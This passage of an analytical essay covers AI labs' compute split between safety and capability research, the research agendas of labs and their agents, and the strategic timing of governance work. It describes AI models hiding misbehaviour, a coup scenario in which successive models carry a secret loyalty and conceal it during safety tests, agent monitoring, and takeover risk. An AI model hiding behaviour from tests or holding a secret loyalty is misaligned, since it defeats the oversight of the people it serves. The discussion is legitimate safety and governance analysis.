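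Dean and Larsen propose a strict rule that counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's 6 percent figure is based on much the same principle. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think this is acceptable as long as a lab can't greatly improve its models with compute labelled as something other than capability research.

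In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain the reasons for such a rule. They want a definition under which limiting capability research would slow AI progress even if labs tried to relabel their work. They therefore consider it a smaller mistake to count harmless work as capability research than to miss work that speeds up progress. The most robust definition would count everything a lab does as capability research, but it would leave a lab under such a limit with no compute for safety. They worry little about work that uses hardly any compute, since it barely affects the total.

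An invented disclosure by Dean and Larsen shows how much the labels for compute matter. Their example lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for other research. The rest serves customers, runs safety classifiers or sits idle. If all of the other research counts as safety research, safety's share of research compute is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's.

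Suppose that half of this safety research is one project to make models admit uncertainty. If an auditor reclassifies the project as capability research, safety's share falls to 2 ÷ 68, or 2.9 percent. If the auditor keeps it under safety and agrees to count another project of the same size there too, the share rises to 6 ÷ 68, or 8.8 percent. The lab's reported safety research would be three times as large in the second case as in the first, even though each project would use the same amount of computing power in both.

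The capability share hardly changes, from 97 percent in the first case to 91 percent in the second. A strict rule can therefore measure capability research well enough to help with pacing but still give a poor estimate of how much safety research a lab does.

Some compute is also hard to classify as safety or capability research. A safety team that studies Anthropic's newest model depends on a training run that counts entirely as capability research. If the lab counted part of that run as safety research, safety would appear to receive much more compute, although the team would have no more chips for its experiments. Governance and strategy work, by contrast, needs so little compute that a lab could double or abandon it without changing any published percentage.

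### Headcount, time and speed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measurements that would make the compute share easier to interpret. It argues that they are most useful together, since each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track how they distribute their computing power, and that outside researchers could estimate parts of this from public sources, as Epoch AI does. They also suggest that companies report the figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only totals for the whole industry to protect commercial secrets. But if one lab were far ahead, an industry total would hide that lab's choices, which would matter most.

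Headcount is also fairly easy to track. If Anthropic gave safety 6 percent of its research compute but 20 percent of its researchers, the low compute share would more likely reflect safety research's lower need for compute than neglect. If both shares were 6 percent, neglect would be a more plausible explanation. These staff numbers are invented, but a lab could easily publish real ones. Headcount will become less informative as labs automate, because a team of ten with thousands of agents may do more research than a team of fifty with none.

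A record of how safety researchers spend their time could show whether they still write most of their own code or spend the week checking what agents have done. If they spend nearly all their time checking, more agents won't help them much. Chan and colleagues say time use takes more effort to measure, and they suggest that outside groups build software to track it.

The most useful measurement may be how much AI speeds up safety teams compared with capability teams. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start by surveying their staff and testing AI systems on research tasks. Surveys are easy to run, but researchers may misjudge how much faster they have become. A randomised trial comparing researchers working with and without AI would take much more effort.

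Redwood Research's model of research speed raises labour to the power of 0.55. Suppose AI makes capability staff four times as fast and safety staff only twice as fast, while each group keeps the same share of compute. Safety's output relative to capability's would then fall to 0.5^0.55, or about 68 percent, of its previous level. Safety research can therefore fall behind even when a lab truthfully reports that it has protected its safety budget.

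Chan and colleagues think this could happen, partly because AI systems might hide their misbehaviour, which would make safety progress hard to measure. They also say it is unclear whether AI currently improves productivity more or less in safety teams than in other teams.

### Growing budgets and other limits

A small share of a fast-growing budget can be a lot of compute. Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. If safety research received 4.4 percent of that spending in both periods, the safety budget rose from about $190 million to $830 million. Even if its share had fallen by half, the safety budget would have more than doubled. Not all of this growth is extra computing power, because Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

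Whether the share or the amount of compute matters more depends on the problem. A lab with enough compute to build a good test for sycophancy doesn't need more just because its rivals are training bigger models. But if each new model brings new ways to fail, safety research has to keep pace with capability research, so the share matters more. During a capabilities surge, both kinds of problem will exist, and the second kind will probably become more important.

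OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute, which becomes a smaller share as the company's total grows. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had roughly 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that would have been only 1.2 percent of its compute two years later.

More compute may not produce much more safety research. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute it gets doesn't directly reflect how much effort the company puts into it. Gan's model similarly assumes that doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

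In the experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour by Chen and colleagues, all 1,601 attempts took only about 800 chip-hours of training. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100 equivalents and gave safety 4.4 percent of them, safety teams would have about 52,000, enough to do all of that training in about a minute. This leaves out the computing power needed to test the models and run the agents, but even a much higher figure would be a tiny part of the safety teams' computing budget.

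Anthropic's oversight of its own agents is more clearly limited by staff. One system checks what agents are about to do, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority. With more compute, Anthropic could flag more transcripts or have AI examine them more thoroughly, but its staff could not read any more of them.

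Other safety research needs a lot of chips, such as the more ambitious ideas of OpenAI's Superalignment team, or a test of a method against deception that requires training one of the largest models twice. A lab that gives safety 4 percent of its compute may therefore have more than enough for hundreds of small experiments but too little for one large one. To find out whether its safety research is short of compute, the lab could count how many approved experiments are waiting for chips and how many finished ones are waiting for somebody to read the results.

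## Which problems labs have chosen so far

Anthropic's 6 percent estimate doesn't show which safety problems the compute went to. Outsiders have to infer this mainly from the papers labs publish and the large projects they announce. Comparing the two gives some idea of how automation affects which problems labs choose, because people did most of the research in the papers and AI agents did most of the work in the projects.

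### Safety papers from five companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment" and "risk", then used AI models to discard irrelevant papers and sort the others into eight categories. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439.

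They then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper. Counted this way, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers were about safety and reliability, or about one in six. The universities had 438 out of 3,578, or about one in eight. (The study also lists totals of 1,272 and 3,140, but these appear to leave out the safety papers, since adding 255 and 438 gives the larger totals.)

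The companies' safety papers clustered in alignment and in testing and evaluation, mostly of models not yet released. Few dealt with policy and governance or with the effects of products already in use, and hardly any with the safety of AI agents. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for eight high-stakes subjects and found them in only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical settings, while the universities had 53 on each. Only 6 company papers covered persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.AI, which offers AI companions, already faced lawsuits over both.

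Accuracy was an exception. The companies had 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors, or 1.6 percent of their total, and the universities had 28, or 0.8 percent of theirs. If revenue sets the agenda, we would expect this, because customers quickly notice when a model makes things up. We would also expect companies facing lawsuits to publish little research on their own liability, and the companies had only two papers on copyright.

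These small numbers depend on the search terms. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing cancer. Google DeepMind also accounts for 63 percent of the company papers, so the totals reflect its work more than that of Anthropic or OpenAI, which had just over 60 papers each.

Those few papers were heavily cited. OpenAI's averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for university papers. When a lab picks a problem, many outside researchers may therefore work on it too.

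Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk that leads researchers to treat the model itself as the main danger. Their counts can't show which of the two matters more, since a lab might test a model before release because its staff fear a catastrophe or because a dangerous product would be bad for business.

### A forecast based on incentives

In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to predict what companies would neglect. They looked only at technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found 80 such papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each to one research area.

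| Research area | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Stay common |
| Interpretability | 19 | Stay common |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stay common |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Stay common |
| Power seeking | 3 | Grow somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 | Grow somewhat |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Stay neglected |
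| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Grow somewhat |
| Model organisms: simple models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Stay neglected |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stay neglected |
| Control: limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its makers | 0 | Grow somewhat |

The first four areas account for 86 percent of the papers. To make the forecast, Delaney and colleagues asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. They ignored the values of leaders and staff because they weren't sure how those values would affect which topics companies chose, and thought companies might become more driven by profit. This makes their forecast a good test of the view that revenue and rivalry determine what labs research.

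Human feedback does well on all three counts, because training a chatbot on people's ratings makes it less likely to offend users or break the law, and much more helpful. Even among human feedback methods, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer those that were ready to use over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

Companies have weaker incentives to work on multi-agent safety. If AI systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company gains much by preventing it. Building model organisms could even hurt a company. A deliberately deceptive model might alarm the public and lead to new regulation, and a company that knew about a danger might be more likely to lose a negligence case.

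Incentives explain some of the results less well. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's own values and history may explain this better than commercial pressure does. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered model organisms. The study's count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is misleading, because DeepMind had a team working on interactions among AI systems whose papers did not meet the search criteria.

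### Checking the forecast

Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company papers on agents or their interactions, which provides some support. But their data run only eight months past the end of the earlier study and include part of its collection of papers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers a longer period but isn't limited to labs. Silva used AI models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Under a fairly narrow definition of safety, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on alignment training. Over the six years, safety research moved from trying to understand models towards attacking and constraining them.

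The three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect were also scarce across the whole field. Silva counts 19 papers on multi-agent safety, 3 on model organisms and 37 on agent foundations, which is part of safety by design. Together they make up 2.7 percent of the safety papers. The conferences in Silva's count also publish university research, and professors don't have a company's reasons to avoid these topics, so something else may be discouraging both groups, such as the difficulty of getting clear results.

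The conference papers don't show growth in the areas where Delaney and colleagues expected it. Silva found only 2 papers on control and 14 on scheming and deception. Anthropic's recent work fits the forecast better. Its agents have worked on deception, power seeking and hidden uncertainty, and its system for checking agents' actions before they take them is a form of control. The company has a practical reason to pursue this research, because it now relies on agents for much of its own work. A lab can do a lot of this research without submitting a paper to a conference.

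Silva also gives some evidence that easily scored problems come first. About 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69 percent of papers on AI ethics. Only about 1 percent of safety papers studied people, and even fewer examined systems in use or audited them. But machine-learning conferences tend to favour measurable results on any subject, so their choice of papers may explain part of this pattern.

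The study focuses mainly on racial harm. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, and only 8 mentioned race. Researchers had found that some filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Silva's definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics, which explains part of the gap. The study therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, and only 3 described the harm in terms of safety. A lab that separates safety from ethics in the same way could have agents raise a filter's average score without checking whom it treats unfairly.

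### Large automated projects in 2026

The best-documented large project was the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but nobody had translated a full proof into a form a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code.

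Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng and collaborators at Columbia University, which maps how theorems depend on one another so that agents can decide what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. They did sometimes comment on priorities, as when Peng told the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

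Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has £1 million over five years for similar work. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he writes that the project completed a well-known list of 100 theorems for computers to check, which had been a benchmark for 20 years. He says the project added "essentially nothing" to mathematical knowledge, because number theorists were already sure that the proof was right, but he was excited by what it showed about AI's ability to check other mathematics.

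Buzzard had promised to add basic definitions to a shared library of computer-checked mathematics and to write a guide that would help people explore the modern proof, and he still had to do both. He guessed that Anthropic would not write such a guide because it would consider its job done. Proof-checking software can't measure whether a guide helps anyone understand a proof.

Other projects looked for new results in biology. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Claude agents searching DNA databases found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the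 search more than Anthropic suggested. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. Anthropic took two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on successful designs it had already seen.

Several projects concerned computer security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic also had a model scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

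The table adds Anthropic's two experiments on automated alignment research. The last column is partly guesswork, since a company may have reasons it doesn't state.

| Project | Scale | Who picked the problem | How to check results | Likely attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of agents, 11 days | An Anthropic researcher | Proof-checking software | A famous theorem and a hard test for the agents |
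| CRISPR-like systems | About 950 agents, 21 hours | Anthropic, with a disputed amount of guidance | Laboratory experiments | Scientific prestige and possible medical uses |
| Protein design | Up to 48 hours and 12,500 chip-hours | Anthropic, using some competition targets | Laboratory experiments | Scientific prestige and customers in drug research |
| Security proofs | 123 libraries | Anthropic and Theorem | Proof-checking software | Safer software and possible customers |
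| Search for software flaws | More than 1,000 projects over a few months | Anthropic | Reproducing each flaw | Security of the internet and of Anthropic's own systems |
| Cryptography | Two labs, which withheld their methods | Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models | Mathematical checks | Early warning of a dangerous ability |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Nine agents, five days | Anthropic's safety researchers | Comparison with hidden correct answers | Progress on supervising more capable AI |
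| Ten kinds of misbehaviour | Five agents on each, up to 48 hours | Anthropic's safety researchers | Benchmarks | Safer and more reliable models |

### Scores, prestige and products

Every project in the table has a way to check results without relying on opinion. Software can do much of the checking in most of them. Biology is harder because a laboratory has to test what the agents propose. In early October, nobody yet knew what the new enzyme system did. An agent can search a database much faster than people can run the experiments needed to understand what it finds.

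A reliable check can't be the only reason for these choices, because thousands of other theorems would have been just as easy to check as Fermat's. Prestige and Peng's interest in such work are likely reasons for choosing this one. Prestige can also be worth money, and Anthropic announced the Fermat proof, the enzyme system and the security proofs in the eleven weeks before it listed its shares, when good publicity would have been especially valuable. The timing may reflect that motive, but a company whose models improve quickly will have impressive results to announce in most months.

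The commercial motive is clearest in security. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that Anthropic launched a product, Claude Code Security, 15 days later. It would be hard to build a product in 15 days, so Anthropic probably had one in mind during the research. Anthropic says a later scan also covered software that underpins much of its own infrastructure, so it had a reason to do the work even if nobody bought the product.

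The safety projects were fairly small, and their problems may simply have been cheaper to work on. The experiments on ten kinds of misbehaviour used about 800 chip-hours for training, while the protein project allowed up to 12,500. The Fermat agents produced about six billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Those tokens would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million, compared with $18,000 for the project on weak-to-strong supervision.

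None of the eight projects addresses governance or strategy questions, interactions among different companies' AI systems, or new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start.

### What the public record misses

Labs often have good reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues think research on robustness is especially likely to stay private, because it could help attackers get around a company's defences. Rivals could also use some safety research to improve their own models. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention competition as a possible reason.

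Some safety work rarely appears in papers. Several labs run filters against misuse, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. They excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which often describe tests for dangerous abilities. Counting papers can therefore make a lab's routine safety work look neglected.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort. Suppose 50 people spend a year building a system to monitor agents and publish one paper about it, while four people publish eight papers on interpretability. Counting papers would make interpretability look eight times as important to the lab, although monitoring had more than twelve times the staff. Automation may make paper counts even less useful, because agents can write a paper about every experiment they run.

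Announcements have a different bias, toward successes, because companies have little reason to publicise failures. If the Fermat agents had never recovered from their early problems, few people outside Anthropic would have heard of the project. Most of the projects in the table also come from Anthropic, so they may reflect that company's habits more than those of labs in general.

Even the largest of these projects may be tiny compared with a lab's ordinary work. Anthropic could supply all the chip-hours allowed for the protein project in about 38 seconds, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic does not announce most of its agents' work on model development. It has sorted that work into categories, and the number of agent-hours in each would show its priorities far better than its papers or announcements.

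### How well the three views fit

The published papers fit fairly well with the view that revenue and competition determine what labs work on. Companies wrote most about human feedback, which made their products much better, and little about problems for which nobody would blame them. The main exception is interpretability, which was the second most common subject in the companies' papers even though its commercial benefits are indirect and progress is hard to measure well. The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders and staff explain its popularity at the company better than commercial benefit or ease of measurement does.

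The view that easily scored problems come first fits the automated projects better than it fits the papers. This is to be expected if scores matter more once agents produce more results than people can judge. People still chose among the many checkable problems, and they seem to have chosen ones that interested them or would benefit the company.

In many cases, all three views predict the same choice. Reducing hallucinations, for example, is easy to score, pleases customers and matters to safety staff. Finding software flaws has similar advantages. The cryptography findings are slightly more informative, because two rival companies with different leaders both had models working on the subject. This suggests that the companies had some reason other than one leader's beliefs, which could have been rivalry, the ease of checking results or a shared concern about security.

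The best test of whether easy scoring alone attracts automated researchers would be a problem that is easy to score but has no customers and nobody at the lab who particularly cares about it. Cooperation among AI systems from different companies comes fairly close. Automated researchers could have scored their work on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar behaviour that DeepMind published in 2021. If easy scoring were enough, a lab should by now have put many automated researchers on this problem, but none of the projects announced in 2026 and listed here did so.

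## Whether governance and strategy questions can wait

A lab that puts no agents on governance and strategy questions may be neglecting them, or it may be sensibly waiting for better agents. These questions include how to stop a few people from gaining too much power, who may use a powerful model inside the lab and for what, whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection, what countries should agree on, and how fast to develop AI. If AI will answer them much better in two years than people can now, most work on them today is wasted. But if companies and governments make irreversible choices before then, the better answers will come too late to affect those choices.

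### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people should start on many of these questions now. Their argument begins with the growth of research effort, which is about 4 percent a year for humans and, by their estimate, about 25-fold a year for AI. The AI estimate combines a 2.5-fold yearly rise in the computing power available to run models with a tenfold yearly gain in the models' efficiency. If AI systems and people each did one unit of research this year, next year AI would do 25 units and people would do 1.04, so the total would be 13 times as large. They conclude that technology could advance as far in ten years as it otherwise would in a hundred.

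People would then have to make many hard decisions in a short time, about new weapons, governments that no longer need human soldiers or officials, claims to resources in space, and AI systems that might deserve rights. People and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

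The tenfold figure assumes that recent trends continue until AI does as much research as people. Research that depends on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. METR's estimate for Anthropic is only a doubling, and covers only AI's progress on well-specified tasks. But the argument would hold even if technology moved only twice as fast, because a treaty that took six years to negotiate would then have to cope with twelve years' worth of change at today's pace.

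### Which questions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. People who search for new drugs by hand today will achieve little if AI can soon search much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help manage it. They would start early on a challenge if it will arrive before superintelligence (AI far smarter than any person) can help with it. They would also start early if a chance to deal with it will disappear before then, or if early work would bring AI's help sooner or to more people.

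By this test, the question of how fast to proceed can't wait for superintelligence, because developers will already have chosen a pace by the time they build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the fastest period could be made less chaotic if the leading country built up a long lead and used it to slow down, or if governments required safety tests before release. They also suggest speeding up AI research now, which would leave less room for sudden improvement later. Since this conflicts with slowing down, a lab that wants a manageable surge needs to know which approach would help more before choosing.

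Questions about the status of digital minds, AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, can only partly wait. Better AI could help with the science of consciousness. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build some systems that act as if they have feelings, because customers want companions, and to train systems to deny having feelings when the subject is inconvenient. By the time a superintelligent adviser exists, companies may own vast numbers of these systems and depend on their work. The adviser's opinion would also be hard to trust if its maker had trained it to give a particular answer. Some legal problems are already clear. For example, if every AI system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would have the most political power.

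The best opportunity for international agreements may come while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of doing so, China has a 20 percent chance, and the winner controls everything. Suppose also that each country values a share of control at the square root of that share, so the first half of control is worth more to it than the second.

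| | Value of racing for everything | Value of agreeing to an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| China | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both countries prefer the split. Once the United States has won, however, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth only 0.89. The opportunity may disappear even earlier, because if the American chance of winning rises to 95 percent, racing is worth 0.95 to the United States and it will turn down the same deal. The agreement would have to bind the winner, which is very difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could help with that, so work on binding the winner may benefit from waiting, even though the bargain itself doesn't.

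People sometimes have to act early to be able to postpone a decision. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would give them time to ask better AI systems how to govern such settlement.

The test doesn't settle a lab's priorities, because MacAskill and Moorhouse say most of the challenges they list need work now. A manager with ten spare agents would still have to judge where early work would change the outcome most.

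### The case for waiting

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out a plan in which people hand over almost all work on safety, outside threats and strategic decisions to AI systems once those systems are slightly more capable than the job requires. The systems might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so they could redo a year of one person's strategy work in about 12 days. Redwood thinks judgement as good as top human experts' would probably be enough, even though those experts disagree strongly. The systems could pursue many strategies at once, and experiments could settle some of the disagreements.

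The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because one of their jobs would be to make later systems wiser and more trustworthy. Redwood tentatively gives them a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, if they start out good enough.

Early strategy work can also become outdated. Anthropic made a commitment to pause in 2023 and dropped it less than two and a half years later, partly because governments had moved slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves write that nobody in 1925 could have precisely foreseen the next century's challenges, and that new ideas might overturn how people think about the challenges they list.

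The remaining argument is that technical safety must come first. A lab can't rely on strategic advice from a system that may be secretly working against it. And if such a system took control, nobody could enforce a treaty or a law on digital minds.

This is a good reason to put more effort into technical safety, but a weak reason to put none into strategy. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI takes control regardless of any work on digital minds, that work is worth half what it would be if AI could never take control. That may still be a lot when hardly anyone is doing it. Strategy research also needs very little compute, so it competes with technical safety mainly for people's time. Some strategy questions also affect whether technical safety succeeds. For example, a decision to slow down would give safety researchers more time.

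Redwood also thinks some questions can't wait. It calls a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time, so somebody has to work out how to do that before the handover. It wants people to keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. It also proposes that people could keep making strategic decisions for a while if the AI systems were ready for everything else.

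Waiting therefore makes more sense for analysis than for commitments. A lab would lose little by leaving a long report on treaty design to next year's agents, but it could lose a great deal if it waited a year to decide who may give orders to its most powerful model.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help people seize power, a question that a lab's leaders may have personal reasons to avoid. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems loyal to one person replace them, this check on that person's power disappears.

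A coup could start inside an AI lab. A chief executive replaces staff with agents that follow any legal instruction and has them make the next models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successors and hides it during safety tests. Eventually the army buys robots that run on these models, and the chief executive orders the robots to seize power. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army.

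This would take far more capable AI than existed in 2025, and an army willing to give autonomous systems real force. The early steps would take less. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic has good reason to use these reviews, since it estimates that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. There is no sign that anyone has given these models a secret loyalty, but as models both write and review more of the code, fewer people would be able to notice one.

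How to prevent an AI-enabled coup is a poor question to postpone. A small group could seize power with AI well short of superintelligence and would then control any superintelligence built later, so nobody else could use that system to undo the coup.

Davidson and colleagues want labs to audit their models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and make their security strong enough to stop their own senior executives. They also want labs to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. Agents could do some of this research because its results can be scored reliably. For example, they could plant a loyalty in a model and check whether an auditor finds it. But the executives who decide how many chips the auditors get may be the people the auditors most need to investigate.

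Leaders have a reason to agree to such rules early. While none of them knows who will end up with the most powerful AI, each can gain from rules that stop the others. A leader who is already far ahead has less to gain.

### When a lab studies whether to restrain itself

A lab has a milder conflict of interest whenever its agents study whether it should slow down, share control or accept regulation. The lab chooses the question, trains the agents and decides what to publish. Redwood worries that developers will be biased towards building ever more capable models and may use safety as an excuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology, and that an AI adviser could just confirm what its user already believes.

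Cheap research can make this worse. Suppose the evidence favours a delay, but each report by an agent has a 30 percent chance of recommending a launch anyway. A manager who asks for ten independent reports has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one that recommends the launch. A company that pays a consultant for one report has much less choice. The lab could avoid this by fixing the question in advance and publishing all ten reports.

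Anthropic is the best-documented example of a lab that studies these subjects. It set up the Anthropic Institute to research AI's effects on society and, at the same time, expanded a separate public policy team that works on subjects where the company already has a position. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (May 2026) lists 35 topics. Twelve are about the economy, including jobs, productivity and how to share the gains from AI. Only four are about AI systems that do AI research, but they include some of the hardest strategic questions. One is whether governments or companies, if either, should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion. Another is how to run a fire drill that would test the decisions of a lab's leaders and board.

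The list doesn't cover how to stop a lab's leaders from using its models to seize power, or whether AI systems have moral status, though Anthropic studies the latter elsewhere. The list does have some connection to the company's own governance, because Anthropic developed it with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, and expects the institute's work to inform the trust's decisions.

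The largest sum is for economic questions. In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research through its Economic Futures Research Fund, which is meant to help society prepare for AI's effects on the economy. This is a useful subject, and some of the researchers may recommend policies that cost AI companies money. But the research mostly concerns how other people should adapt to AI, and a lab can pay for it without reconsidering how fast it develops AI.

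Some of Anthropic's conclusions suit its business well. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should tighten export controls on AI chips and stop Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The company thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would also hold back Anthropic's competitors and make its models harder to copy.

The argument may still be right. Anthropic points out that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models, and that a close race pressures labs to skip safety work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see advantages in a long lead, but would combine it with a credible promise to share power and benefits with the countries that fall behind. A lead also carries a risk that is easy to overlook in a paper on rivalry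 with China. Davidson and colleagues think coups are more likely if one project is far ahead of the rest, so a lead for the United States is safer if several American labs share it.

Other conclusions partly go against the company's interests. In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. It expected that it would slow down or pause too if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. But it wrote that a pause by one lab would achieve much less, because another lab would take the lead.

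A conclusion that could reduce a lab's sales is better evidence of honest research than one that would increase them. However, Anthropic has offered to slow down only if its rivals do too, so it gives up little unless they accept. If they did, Anthropic would lose some growth but might keep its position. A finding that Anthropic should slow down alone would be stronger evidence of honest research, but its published conclusion is that this would accomplish much less than a joint slowdown.

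### Why the answers are hard to check

Outsiders could worry less about a lab's motives if they could check its answers. This is often easy in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who paid for it. Nobody has a similar check for a recommendation about when to pause. Its effects may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. If a lab pauses and no catastrophe follows, the pause may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

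Agents can also agree on every fact and still give different advice. Suppose that delaying a powerful system by a year would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that the system would otherwise develop medicines that save 10 million lives during that year. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 8 million lives on average. An agent that counts only people alive today would advise against the delay. One that also counts future generations would recommend it, because extinction would prevent them from existing. More computing power could improve both estimates without settling which agent is right.

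The choice of agent is therefore partly a choice of values. A writer for Forethought prefers AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ a lot from current practice, over systems that keep to present-day moral beliefs. The writer fears that the latter would make the moral mistakes of the 21st century permanent. Others would be more afraid of giving power to a system that might reject their values.

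### Automated forecasting

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategy to score. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had AI models compare pairs of technology ventures and predict which would raise more money. They also collected predictions from 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBA training. The correlation between people's rankings and the actual results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put nearly four out of five pairs in the right order. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* explains that the models could not have memorised the results, because their training data ended before the ventures launched.

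Teams that combined people and AI did no better than the best model alone. So adding human reviewers may not make an AI forecast more accurate, though a lab could still want them for other reasons.

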